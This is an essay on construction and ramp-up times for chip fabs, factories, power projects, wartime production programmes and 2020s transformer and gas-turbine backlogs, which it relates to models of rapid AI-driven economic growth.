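Once a factory is built, raising production to the planned rate can take another year or more. Tesla's factory near Berlin took about two years to build and another year to reach 5,000 cars a week, roughly half the planned rate. Some plants never reach their planned output. The Swedish company Northvolt made its first battery cell at the end of 2021, but its factory produced less than 1% of its intended annual output in 2023, and the company went bankrupt in 2025.

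### Fab building times by country

Fabs, the factories that make computer chips, are better documented than most plants. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. The average was 584 days in Japan, 620 in South Korea, 654 in Taiwan, 701 in China and 736 in the Americas, where most of the fabs are in the United States.

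The average time to build a chip plant, or fab, in the United States rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new fabs fell from 55 to 22. China built 75 fabs in the 2000s and 95 in the 2010s, and its average fell from 747 days to 675. Taiwan's average rose from 610 days to 703 and then fell to 642. Larger fabs didn't necessarily take longer to build. Chinese fabs able to process at least 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) a month took 655 days on average, less than the average for all Chinese fabs.

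VerWey attributes America's slowness partly to permits, but the count of days starts when construction begins, so permits obtained beforehand can't explain the difference. The sample also leaves out fabs that had not started production by December 2020, so the true averages for the 2010s may be somewhat longer.

Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, estimates that permits and design take about six months in Taiwan and construction another 13, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. In the United States, the figures are 14 and 24 months. Eight months of the 19-month difference therefore come before construction starts. Taiwanese crews work around the clock, and they need less detailed drawings because they have built so many fabs. American builders had less practice and were competing with other industries for electricians and other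 skilled workers, according to McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs*.

### TSMC in Arizona and Japan

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, has been building chip plants in Arizona and in Kumamoto, southern Japan, at the same time.

| Fab | Construction began | Original date for production | Actual or current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | April 2021 | 2024 | Late 2024 |
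| Kumamoto, first | April 2022 | End of 2024 | December 2024 |
| Arizona, second | By December 2022 | 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
| Kumamoto, second | Planned for 2024 | End of 2027 | December 2028 |

TSMC's first fab in Japan took 32 months from groundbreaking to mass production, about a year less than its first in Arizona. But the buildings went up at a similar speed. Kajima finished the Japanese one in about 20 months, which DIGITIMES reports was faster than TSMC had asked for. In Arizona, the first equipment arrived in December 2022, also 20 months after construction began, according to TSMC (2022).

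Most of the difference arose after that. Mass production at Kumamoto began a year after the building was finished, while production in Arizona began about two years after the first machines arrived. In July 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, postponed Arizona's production to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers able to install the most advanced equipment (Fierce Sensors, *TSMC's Arizona plant delayed into 2025 amid worker shortage*). He said the company might fly in technicians from Taiwan (Gordon 2023, *TSMC complains it can't find enough skilled workers*), but volume production began in late 2024. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Arizona fab makes far more advanced chips. Kumamoto uses processes between 28 and 12 nanometres (SiliconANGLE 2024, *TSMC begins mass-producing chips at newly opened fab in Japan*), and Arizona uses a 4-nanometre process. These labels identify generations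 of technology, with smaller numbers for newer ones.

The second Arizona fab has been slower. TSMC finished the structure in 2025 but planned to start moving in equipment only in the last quarter of 2026, according to Monica Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). The company at one point expected production in 2028, but moved the date up to the second half of 2027 because American customers pressed for it (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026)), so at least part of the long schedule was a business decision. If TSMC keeps to the new date, this fab will take about 7 to 14 months to go from its first equipment to volume production, compared with two years for the first.

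TSMC's third Arizona fab is due to receive equipment in September 2027, and the company broke ground on a fifth on 4 December 2026 without giving a production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

TSMC's second fab in Kumamoto, Japan, has also been delayed. In 2024 the company expected it to open by the end of 2027. In February 2026 TSMC decided to make 3-nanometre chips there instead of older types. The fab was still under construction in October, with production due in December 2028, according to Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026). The first phase will process 6,000 wafers a month, compared with 48,000 wafers of older chip types in the original plan. TSMC plans to move faster in Taiwan, where a newly announced 3-nanometre fab in Tainan is due to start production in the first half of 2028 (Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan*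 (2026)).

### Why a finished building is far from a working fab

A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so a chip plant needs a clean room with constantly filtered air. Contractors also install separate pipes for very pure water, gases, chemicals and waste. They test the air and every connection point before equipment can be installed. To save time, some contractors assemble the pipes on racks elsewhere and bring the finished racks to the site, according to the construction company JE Dunn.

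A large modern fab may contain 2,000 machines, called tools, each with about 50 connections for power, gases, liquids and exhaust, which makes about 100,000 connections to fit and test. The tools also need precise adjustment. After a magnitude 7 earthquake struck Kumamoto in July 2026, construction of TSMC's second fab there resumed within a day, while technicians at the first were still inspecting and recalibrating its equipment, as Joseph Chen reported in *TSMC* (2026).

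The next stage is qualification, in which engineers run test wafers through each tool to check that it works to specification, then through the whole sequence. Customers also test their own chip designs on the new line. Even when every tool works, many of the first chips may be faulty. The share of chips that work is called the yield, and raising it is slow because small faults accumulate. In a process with 1,000 steps, 37% of the chips would survive if each step ruined one in a thousand, and 90% would survive if each step ruined one in ten thousand.

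An advanced wafer spends about three months in production, so engineers may wait that long to see the full effect of a change. They can shorten the wait by testing a few steps at a time, and can try many changes in parallel. Copying a process that already works helps most. TSMC had made 4-nanometre chips in Taiwan for years, and its first Arizona fab reached yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix.

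Intel's Fab 52 in Arizona had to introduce a new process, called 18A. Construction began in 2021. Two years later, part of the clean room was weather-tight and builders had begun flushing out the dust (Intel, 2023). The trade magazine ENR reported that the fab would open in 2024, but Windows Central's *Inside Intel's Fab 52* says construction took four years.

These delays slow economic growth less than they otherwise would, because much of the money is spent late in the project. VerWey puts the building shell at 20–40% of a fab's total cost, and most of the rest pays for equipment. If the shell accounts for a quarter of the cost and spending is even within each stage, the average dollar would be spent about 10 months before production began on the first Kumamoto fab's schedule, and about 17 months before on the Arizona fab's.

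If all capital had these lags, an economy that could otherwise grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year would grow by about 68% a year on Kumamoto's schedule and 53% on Arizona's. Both rates are well above the threshold for explosive growth. The calculation leaves out the time needed to make the tools, which depends on a few specialized suppliers.

### Overruns and modular projects

Plans for large projects are usually too optimistic. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies such projects, has collected records of more than 16,000 of them in 136 countries. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and the journalist Dan Gardner report that only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

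Overruns vary greatly by project type. The table combines Flyvbjerg and Gardner's cost figures with average delays from Benjamin Sovacool, Alex Gilbert and Daniel Nugent's *An International Comparative Assessment of Construction Cost Overruns for Electricity Infrastructure* (2014), a study of 401 power projects.

| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Projects at least 50% over budget | Average time overrun |
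|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 64% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | 37% | 64% |
| Fossil fuel power stations | 16% | 14% | 10% |
| Wind farms | 13% | 7% | 10% |
| Solar farms | 1% | 2% | None |

Flyvbjerg explains much of this by modularity, which means building something large from many identical small parts. A solar farm may have a million panels from the same factory. Crews repeat one task thousands of times and get better at it, a faulty panel affects only a few others, and the owner can sell power from the first rows before the last ones are installed.

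A nuclear reactor has many systems, and it can't produce power until all the essential ones work. If 20 systems each had a 95% chance of being ready on time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would be ready on time would be 36%. Mistakes are also slow to correct, because safety rules can rightly require crews to remove and redo work that inspectors reject.

Practice shortens construction even for nuclear reactors. China's first AP1000, an American-designed reactor at Sanmen, took nine years from first concrete to grid connection. Vogtle 3 in the US state of Georgia, which has the same design, took about ten. China was building other reactors in five or six years at the time, so unfamiliarity with the design probably explains much of the delay at Sanmen. When China started building a local version at the same site in 2022, it planned to finish in about five years.

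An overrun measures the error in a forecast, not the speed of construction, so a reactor that takes ten years as planned has no overrun but still ties up capital for a decade. In an economy doubling every year or two, investors would have a strong reason to prefer solar farms and other projects that can start producing one section at a time.

### Physical limits and other causes of delay

Some steps take time however many workers or robots are available. Concrete hardens through a chemical reaction with water. Engineers usually specify the strength it must reach after 28 days, but crews can often build on it within days, and they can also use parts that hardened in a factory before delivery. On soft ground, builders may have to pile up earth and leave it for months so that the soil settles before they pour the foundations.

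A new furnace's heat-resistant lining contains water, and steam can burst the lining if operators heat it too quickly. Drying takes days for many furnaces. A new set of coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for blast furnaces, takes two or three months to heat because the bricks expand and could crack if heated faster. Chemical plants are also slow to start up, because after each change in temperature or flow, the whole process may need hours or days to settle before operators can judge the result.

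These steps probably account for only a few months of a typical two-year factory project. They matter more for a fab with a new process. Three full rounds of test wafers, run one after another, would take about nine months even if robots had installed all the equipment in a day.

Most of the remaining time has other causes. American air pollution law requires some permits before construction can start, and CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* identifies these as a major past source of delay for fabs. McKinsey reports that mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems often arrived late even when builders had ordered them well in advance. Companies also stop work when demand is weak. Installing the tools accounts for about half the cost of a fab, so companies may leave a finished shell empty during a downturn in the chip market (Semiconductor Engineering's *Building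 Smarter, Better Fabs*).

Ordinary building times therefore depend on working hours, laws and business decisions at least as much as on physics. Construction takes 13 months in Taiwan and 24 in America, so America's time is not a physical minimum, and Taiwan's may not be either. Sufficiently skilled robots could work at night and install tools without years of training.

But the fastest projects often draw on resources from elsewhere, as the lithium boom did. The governor of Kumamoto joked that almost all the cranes in Japan had gone to build TSMC's fab. In a general boom, other sites would need cranes too.

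## Wartime and other crash building programmes

Between 1940 and 1945 the US government put speed ahead of cost across much of industry. Its spending rose from 9% of GDP to 44% (Ilzetzki 2023, *Learning by Necessity*). In March 1942 the War Production Board, which directed the industrial effort, gave officials three criteria for placing contracts. The first was speed of delivery, and the other two were about making good use of scarce plants and machinery. Price had been one of twelve criteria in 1940 but was no longer on the list (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer 2020, *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*).

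### Aluminium, ships and bombers

The table shows how fast output rose in four of the best-known programmes. The rubber figures come from ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008), and some of the others are approximate.

| Programme | Early output | Peak output | Months between | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic rubber for tyres | 3,300 tonnes (mid-1942) | 768,000 tonnes (1945) | About 36 | Butadiene, then natural rubber for blending |
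| Aluminium smelting | 187,000 tonnes (1940) | 835,000 tonnes (1943) | 36 | Electricity |
| Liberty ships | First deliveries (December 1941) | About 100 a month (1943) | About 18 | Steel |
| Willow Run bombers | First bomber (September 1942) | Over 400 a month (1944) | About 20 | Skilled workers, design changes |

Smelting a tonne of aluminium took about 22,000 kilowatt-hours during the war, so the wartime increase in output needed roughly 1.6 gigawatts of continuous power. Much of it came from the Bonneville and Grand Coulee dams in the north-west of the United States, which the government had begun in the 1930s to create jobs. Engineers also installed two generators at Grand Coulee that had been built for a dam in California. By 1944 the United States had more aluminium than it needed, and the government closed some smelting lines.

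Liberty ships were simple cargo vessels based on an old British design, and eighteen yards built 2,710 of them. The first took about eight months to build, but by 1943 the average was about six weeks. Crews welded large sections together on land and then lifted them into place. New shipyards also opened quickly. Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade* describes one on San Francisco Bay that the industrialist Henry Kaiser helped to build, where work on the first ship began three months after crews started driving piles into the mud. By mid-1942 there was too little steel for all the yards. In July the government cancelled a contract with the boatbuilder Andrew Higgins for a huge new shipyard, and it could show investigators evidence of the shortage, according to Naval Gazing (2021).

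Ford began building the Willow Run plant near Detroit in spring 1941, and it took about three years to reach its goal of a bomber an hour. Ford's methods suited a product that stayed the same, but the air force kept changing the design, and Ford eventually refused to make more changes on the assembly line. Thousands of new aircraft therefore flew straight from factories to modification centres, where mechanics tore out some of the new equipment and replaced it, according to Field's *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (2018). Production figures somewhat overstate how fast usable bombers arrived, because they count these aircraft as finished when they left the factory.

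American aircraft output rose from 6,086 in 1940 to 96,318 in 1944, doubling about once a year. But engineers had designed all the main models before the United States entered the war. The programme sped up the manufacture of existing designs much more than the development of new ones.

### Synthetic rubber

In early 1942 Japan captured the plantations that had supplied 97% of America's natural rubber. Chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber for tyres from styrene and butadiene. Companies were already making styrene commercially, but butadiene had no other use, so there was no existing supply to divert.

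Standard Oil had a plan for a synthetic rubber industry by November 1940. Jesse Jones, who controlled much of the government's lending, cancelled it three months later to save money. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, construction had not started on any butadiene plant, according to *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field, 2026). Indecision therefore accounted for more than a year of the programme's lead time, counted from the first plan.

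Construction was fast once it began. At Institute, West Virginia, the first butadiene unit started production less than ten months after work on it began in April 1942. Even so, no complete butadiene plant was ready until April 1943. The government had promised about 400,000 tonnes of synthetic tyre rubber for that year, and the industry delivered less than half.

Alcohol was a faster source of butadiene than petroleum, though petroleum was cheaper in the long run. Three plants using alcohol supplied three-quarters of the total up to June 1944, and produced far more than their designers had planned. The plants using petroleum needed more equipment and relied on a less tested process. The three largest did not start production until 1944, and then ran below their planned capacity. Alcohol was faster partly because the country had large grain surpluses left from the Depression.

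The petroleum plants also competed for valves, pumps, heat exchangers and some raw material with refineries that made aviation fuel. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959), a study for the US Senate, presents this conflict as an example of poor planning. The first 200,000 tonnes of synthetic rubber a year might have been essential to the war, but by 500,000 tonnes some of it would have gone to uses of no military importance. The Rubber Survey Committee, which reviewed the programme for President Roosevelt in 1942, nevertheless recommended adding about 140,000 tonnes to its planned annual capacity.

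The rubber shortage continued as synthetic output grew, because manufacturers had to blend synthetic rubber with natural rubber for most products, and large aircraft tyres needed natural rubber alone. The stock of natural rubber fell from about 640,000 tonnes in April 1942 to 95,000 at the end of 1944. The blends also took longer to mix, and from January to August 1944 mixing machines limited the output of rubber goods. Labour became the limit later that year, followed in early 1945 by carbon black, a powder that strengthens tyres.

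Two other attempts to get rubber quickly failed. Congress paid for farmers to grow guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber, but guayule takes four years to mature, and farmers ploughed most of it under before it yielded much. Wild rubber from Latin America came to only about a quarter of the amount forecast for 1944. Field calculates that stockpiling natural rubber before the war would have cost about a third as much as building and running the synthetic plants. This assumes that Asian growers would have supplied over a million extra tonnes at the pre-war price.

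### Why output per worker rose

The hours needed to build each ship and aircraft fell quickly during the war. Economists long treated this as a classic case of learning by doing, in which workers and managers improve with practice, but later research found several other causes.

Shipyards building Liberty ships were adding cranes and welding equipment while their workers gained experience. Thompson (2001), *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, estimated a much smaller effect of learning after including new records of this investment. Thompson also found that the shipyards gained some of their speed by doing lower-quality work. Poor welds caused hulls and decks to crack, and some ships sank as a result.

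Lafond and colleagues asked how much of the fall in costs came from experience and how much would have come with time anyway. Their equation for the cost of one unit is

c = c₀ Z^(−b) e^(−at)

where Z is the total number made so far, t is time, and a and b measure the two effects. In peacetime it is hard to separate them, because total production usually grows steadily over time. During the war, production of many items rose sharply and then fell as military needs changed. Ford's output of one armoured car peaked in September 1943, four months after production began, and then dropped sharply, but the hours needed per car kept falling.

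Using data on hundreds of products, Lafond and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to time, with large differences between products. An economy trying to fit decades of growth into a few years would therefore have less time for costs to fall. Suppose a product's cost halves in two years, with experience and time contributing equally. If the factory made the same number of units in one year instead of two, the cost would fall by only about 40%. But the effect of time includes new equipment and ideas from other industries, which might also arrive faster in a boom.

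Ilzetzki studied aircraft plants month by month. The military tended to give orders to the plants it expected to do well, so plants with more orders might have been more productive anyway. Ilzetzki therefore used changes in the national output of each broad type of aircraft, such as bombers, because these changes depended mainly on strategy. When demand rose by 1%, the average plant's productivity rose by about a third of 1%, after allowing for how intensively it used its equipment. The gains were 60–100% larger at plants already short of capacity. Those plants were more likely to adopt assembly lines, send work to subcontractors and reduce absenteeism.

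The plants with the least room to expand found the most ways to produce more, which is encouraging evidence about capacity limits. However, subcontracting depends on other companies having spare capacity.

Field's calculations for manufacturing as a whole seem to contradict these findings. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) calculates that total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital, fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944 and was still about 9% below its 1941 level in 1948. Field mainly blames the sudden switch from familiar to unfamiliar products, along with shortages that left factories waiting for parts.

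Both results can be true. Suppose the cost of one bomber falls from 100 to 60, and the factory then switches to a better model whose cost falls from 400 to 180. If the new bomber is worth one and a half old ones, the same capacity as one old bomber now costs 120. Costs fell during both production runs, but bombing capacity ended up costing 20% more than at the start.

It is hard to decide how many old bombers a new one is worth, because the government was the only buyer and there was no market price. Field (2025) reports in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* that wartime statisticians assumed weapons prices were flat. The comparison between 1941 and 1948 is more reliable, because factories were making mostly civilian goods in both years, but the result depends on which capital is counted. An earlier calculation by Field, which left out government-owned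 factories, put the fall at 0.55% a year instead of 1.4%.

The economist Robert Gordon argues that wartime learning raised American productivity permanently, while Field thinks most of what was learned was useless once production of the weapons stopped. Lafond and colleagues treat wartime orders as largely independent of cost, but Ilzetzki finds signs that orders followed productivity at individual plants, so the Lafond estimate may overstate the effect of experience.

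### Tesla in Shanghai and xAI in Memphis

Tesla broke ground on its Shanghai car factory on 7 January 2019. Trial production began in October, after nine months instead of the usual two to three years, and the first cars went to employees on 30 December. The often-quoted construction time of 168 days counts only working days.

The city had provided a site in an industrial zone, state-owned banks lent much of the money, and officials approved the plans in stages so that work could start before every drawing was ready. Tesla was already making the same car in California. At first only about 30% of the parts came from China, so the company didn't have to wait for a complete local supply chain.

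The AI company xAI announced its first Memphis data centre in June 2024 and had installed 100,000 Nvidia processors there by early September. Its owner, Elon Musk, said the project took 122 days from start to finish. Doubling the number of processors took another 92 days.

xAI saved time by using an empty factory that had belonged to the appliance maker Electrolux. Other companies had already made the processors and servers. The local grid could not supply enough electricity at first, so xAI brought in mobile gas turbines and batteries. Local officials treated the turbines as temporary and let them run without an air pollution permit, which environmental groups said was illegal. The county approved 15 turbines in July 2025. For its second Memphis data centre, xAI again bought an existing building, in March 2025, and put turbines across the state line in Mississippi.

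The 122 days therefore cover fitting out a building and connecting equipment, but not making the chips, building the chip plants or expanding the grid.

### From one fast project to a whole economy

People remember these projects because they were fast, so they are not a fair sample of attempts to build quickly. They also needed only a small part of the available supplies. If a project uses 2% of the world's output of some machine, its owner can often get the machines sooner by paying more. Fifty such projects would use the entire output, so they could not all get their machines sooner this way.

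The American war effort is a better test because it expanded many industries at once, but it also relied on diverting resources from civilian production. In 1939 carmakers used 18% of the country's steel and 80% of its rubber. The government stopped car production in February 1942, and manufacturers sent half-finished parts and specialized tools to be melted down. The government also halted production of refrigerators and washing machines. According to Field, transport equipment other than cars, including ships and aircraft, rose from 2.2% of manufacturing output in 1941 to 20.7% in 1944, then fell to 2.7% by 1948.

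Total output grew much more slowly than weapons output. Official figures show real GDP about 77% higher in 1944 than in 1940, a rise of roughly 15% a year. That is half the threshold for explosive growth, and the economy started with millions unemployed and many underused factories. The exact rate is uncertain because weapons are hard to price.

The stock of factories and machines grew more slowly still. Field estimates that government-owned plant was equal to 8% of private manufacturing capital in 1941 and 50% in 1944. If the private stock stayed level, the total grew by about 12% a year, a rate that would double it in just over six years. In Binder's model of an automated economy that starts with today's equipment, the first doubling takes four to five years.

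An economy could add to its capital faster than the wartime economy did, because the government spent far more on weapons and soldiers than on new factories. The armed forces also grew from 1.6 million people in 1941 to over 12 million in 1945, which took workers away from industry. An automated economy would have more labour and could use much of its steel and machinery to build more factories. But it couldn't rely for long on stopping car production to free up steel, because after one or two doublings it would need far more than carmakers had ever used.

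## Equipment shortages in the 2020s

Demand for electrical equipment has jumped in the 2020s, and each manufacturer has had to decide for itself how much to expand. During the Second World War, by contrast, the US government told carmakers to build bombers and paid for many of the factories. Orders for electrical equipment picked up around 2021, as power companies replaced ageing equipment and connected new wind and solar farms. They rose much further when technology companies began building large data centres for AI. By July 2026 the American manufacturer GE Vernova was taking reservations for gas turbines for delivery in 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026).

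### Why this equipment is slow to make

A transformer changes the voltage of electricity. Power stations need transformers to raise the voltage for long-distance lines, and towns and factories need them to lower it. The largest weigh hundreds of tonnes. Workers stack thin sheets of special steel into a core, wind insulated copper around it, partly by hand, and dry the assembly for days, because moisture would ruin the insulation. Most large transformers are custom designs, so manufacturers can't stockpile them.

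A gas turbine burns gas and uses the hot exhaust to spin a generator. The first blades the exhaust reaches work in gas hotter than their metal's melting point, so they need tiny cooling channels. Foundries often cast each blade as a single crystal so that it keeps its strength. Few foundries can make such blades.

Switchgear is the set of switches and circuit breakers that connects circuits and protects them from faults. A high-voltage breaker has to interrupt a very large current within a few hundredths of a second. Every design must pass demanding tests, so a buyer can't easily switch to a new supplier.

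A lithography tool projects circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The most advanced tools use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which they produce by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. Glass absorbs this light, so the tools focus it with mirrors that are smooth to a fraction of a nanometre. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV tools.

### Transformers

Tuddenham (2026) reports in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* that American buyers waited about six months for a transformer in 2022 and more than two years in 2026. Waits depend on size, and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the wait for large power transformers at around 50 weeks in 2021. In its 2025 survey the average was 128 weeks, and 144 weeks for the units that connect power stations to the grid. Prices also rose, but not by enough to clear the queue. Wood Mackenzie estimated that large transformers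 cost 77% more in 2025 than in 2019, and that demand for them had more than doubled.

Electricity use had grown by only 1% or 2% a year, and forecasters now expect it to rise by 21% by 2030. A small increase in growth can cause a severe shortage because demand for new equipment depends on how fast the grid is growing, as well as on how much old equipment needs replacing. If transformers last 40 years, 2.5% of them need replacing each year. When electricity use grows by 1% a year, the grid needs new transformers equal to 3.5% of the existing stock. At 5% growth, it needs 7.5%, more than twice as many.

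At 30% growth, equipment makers would have to sell equipment equal to 32.5% of the installed stock each year, more than nine times as much as at 1% growth. An economy entering explosive growth would therefore need a very large increase in its capacity to make capital goods at the start, and its equipment makers would then have to keep growing by 30% a year.

The limited supply of core steel makes it harder to expand transformer production. The cores of large transformers are made of grain-oriented electrical steel, whose aligned crystals make it easy to magnetize in one direction. Only one mill in the United States makes this steel, so a company that opens another American transformer factory has to share that mill's output or import the steel. American utilities already import most of their large transformers.

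In November 2026 Yury Dvorkin and Boyu Yao of Johns Hopkins University published a forecast of these shortages in the journal *Cell Reports Sustainability*. They considered how much equipment the American grid would need if demand grew at different rates, and whether there would be enough copper, steel, nickel, aluminium and manganese to make it. They also modelled a trade disruption that cuts supplies from unstable trading partners by up to 70%. The table gives the shortfalls they expect by 2030, as Tuddenham reports them. The other equipment includes converters, which connect solar farms and batteries to the grid.

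| Scenario | Transformers | Other grid equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Modest demand growth | None | About 16% |
| High demand growth | Almost 15% | 30% |
| High growth and a trade disruption | About 25% | 36% |

Data centres account for up to two-thirds of the expected shortfall. Copper runs short first, possibly in 2027, followed by steel and nickel. In an interview for Trapnell (2026), *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*, Dvorkin said that transformer shortages were likely by 2030 "even without the most aggressive power demand growth". The study finds no transformer shortage with modest growth, so the shortage must begin at a level of growth between the modest and most aggressive scenarios.

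The copper forecast is probably the least worrying part for transformer makers, since they use a small share of the country's copper and could outbid other buyers for it. Core steel has few other uses, so they can't get more by outbidding other industries, and someone has to produce more. Paying extra for finished transformers doesn't increase the supply either, at least at first. Dvorkin expects available transformers to go to whoever pays the highest premium, which may be a data centre company rather than a small utility.

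Utilities could also get more out of the transformers they have. Dvorkin and Yao suggest monitoring the load on each one with cheap sensors, recycling materials from retired units, and using more standard designs so that one transformer can replace another. Standard designs might also help production, because factories could make transformers in series, as wartime shipyards did with Liberty ships.

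### Gas turbines

GE Vernova (2025) had 62 gigawatts (GW) of gas turbines under contract in September 2025. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. The total reached 116 GW in June 2026 and 122 GW in September, and GE Vernova (2026) expects at least 130 GW by the end of the year. These figures include slot reservations, which secure a place in the production schedule before the customer places a firm order.

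The table compares the three largest manufacturers. Most of the figures come from Jaffe (2026), *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*.

| Manufacturer | Under contract in 2026 | Output or capacity per year | Years of work at that rate | Expansion plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 122 GW (September) | About 20 GW | 6.1 | 30 GW a year in 2030 |
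| Siemens Energy | 69 GW (June) | 15–16 GW | 4.5 | 15 more medium-sized turbines, after adding about 30 |
| Mitsubishi | 32–35 GW (June) | – | – | Twice the 2024 capacity |

GE Vernova's 20 GW is better read as capacity than as steady output, since the company shipped only 3 GW in the second quarter of 2026. It also signed contracts for 20 GW that quarter. Siemens Energy shipped 6 GW and booked 15 GW in its June quarter (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). At that rate of shipment, its backlog of nearly 70 GW would take a little under three years to clear, close to its executives' estimate of a wait of three years or more.

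Turbine prices have also risen. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). Data centre operators make up about a fifth of its roughly 100 gas customers. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, said that the rush of American data centre orders had led many other customers to postpone their decisions. Some turbines are therefore going to data centres instead of other projects, much as wartime factories made weapons instead of cars.

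The shortage has brought in other suppliers. The Italian company Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*), and South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in American turbine orders. Both companies already made large turbines, so neither had to learn how from nothing, which would have taken much longer.

Buyers have also found ways around the queue. Some install rows of piston engines or fuel cells, and others buy smaller turbines based on aircraft engines. ProEnergy, an American company, rebuilds engines from retired airliners as generators. Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger jet, sold 29 turbines to the data centre developer Crusoe before the jet had flown. These turbines give the power industry access to capacity in the aircraft industry, but the two industries' capacity overlaps because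 some foundries cast blades for both.

### Queues and building time

GE Vernova had 116 GW of turbines under contract in June 2026, which would take 5.8 years to deliver at 20 GW a year. Making one large turbine takes far less time, perhaps a year or so once the factory has the main parts, so most of the wait comes from the orders ahead. If GE Vernova could double its output, the wait would halve, even if each turbine took just as long to make.

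Binder bases the construction lags on the time taken by transport, installation, commissioning and building. It reasonably leaves out time spent in a queue, which ties up little capital. The customer has usually paid a deposit or a reservation fee, but nobody has used any steel on the turbine yet. Including queueing time in the lags would make a large difference to growth. In an economy whose capital could otherwise grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, a six-year lag on all capital would reduce growth to about 24% a year. If everything took a year to make, the average lag would be six months and growth would be about 81% a year.

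A queue does, however, tie up capital when a customer has built everything else and is waiting for one late part. A finished data centre without a transformer produces nothing, and its servers lose value while they sit idle. Customers can avoid this by ordering the item with the longest wait first, as long as they know how long it will take, but many will misjudge this when waits quadruple in four years.

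Someone still has to build the capacity that would shorten the queue. A turbine maker needs new halls, machine tools and test stands. It also needs more blades and forged rotors, so its suppliers have to expand too, and they need furnaces and presses from other companies. Suppose there are three levels of suppliers and each takes two years to expand. Output rises after two years if they all start at once, but after six if each waits for firm orders from its customer and places orders with its own suppliers only when it has finished expanding.

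*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* allows for the time it takes to expand the industries that make capital goods, but it assumes a planner who knows in advance when to start each expansion. Binder acknowledges that the model leaves out a possible initial period before investors begin to redirect capital towards rapid growth.

That period has been long in the turbine industry. GE Vernova had already added hundreds of workers and machines by late 2025, Utility Dive reported, and its plan for 2030 would raise capacity by 50% in four years, or about 11% a year. Siemens Energy also plans to increase its transformer capacity by 50% by 2030. To keep up with 30% annual growth for four years, capacity would have to almost triple. At 11% a year, the ninefold increase in the earlier transformer example would take about 22 years.

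If GE Vernova's output rose evenly from 20 GW in 2026 to 30 GW in 2030, a customer joining the queue in September 2026 would wait a little under five years instead of six. The queue is still growing, as the company signed contracts for 52 GW in the first nine months of 2026, a rate of about 70 GW a year. If orders continued at that rate and output stayed at 20 GW a year, the wait would grow by two and a half years every year.

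### Why manufacturers expand cautiously

GE Vernova could afford to expand faster if it thought the orders would last. It had $16.8 billion in cash at the end of September 2026, after returning $5.7 billion to shareholders over the previous nine months. In October its board doubled its limit on share buybacks to $20 billion.

Gas turbine manufacturers have good reasons to doubt that high demand will last. Around 2000, American power companies rushed to order turbines because they expected electricity demand and prices to keep rising. They built too many power stations, and after the energy trader Enron collapsed in 2001, lenders withdrew and customers cancelled orders. GE's shipments of large turbines fell by more than half within a few years. Demand slumped again in the 2010s. In 2017 Siemens estimated that the world's factories could make about 400 large turbines a year, but expected demand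 to be only about 110. Siemens and GE then each cut thousands of jobs.

Sales of new equipment fall sharply when growth slows, for the same reason they rise sharply when it speeds up. In the transformer example, a slowdown in electricity growth from 5% to 1% would cut orders by more than half, even though electricity use would still be rising. A manufacturer that had built enough capacity for the boom would then have half of it idle.

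Even a six-year backlog gives limited protection to a manufacturer that expands. Suppose a company has orders for 120 GW, makes 20 GW a year, and needs three years to increase its capacity to 30 GW a year. By then it will have delivered 60 GW, and the remaining 60 GW will keep the enlarged factories busy for only two years. After that, the investment pays off only if customers place more orders. Some of the present backlog may also disappear, since slot reservations are not firm orders and an anxious buyer can reserve slots with more than one manufacturer.

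Moses Sutton, an analyst at the bank BNP Paribas, told Utility Dive that GE Vernova's expansion to 30 GW would depend on firming up future orders. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said in July that more than half of its 2031 production was under contract but that it was too early to say when customers would commit to 2032. Siemens Energy is more confident and thinks high demand could last through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). Mitsubishi is doubling its capacity but says it isn't immediately seeking twice as many orders.

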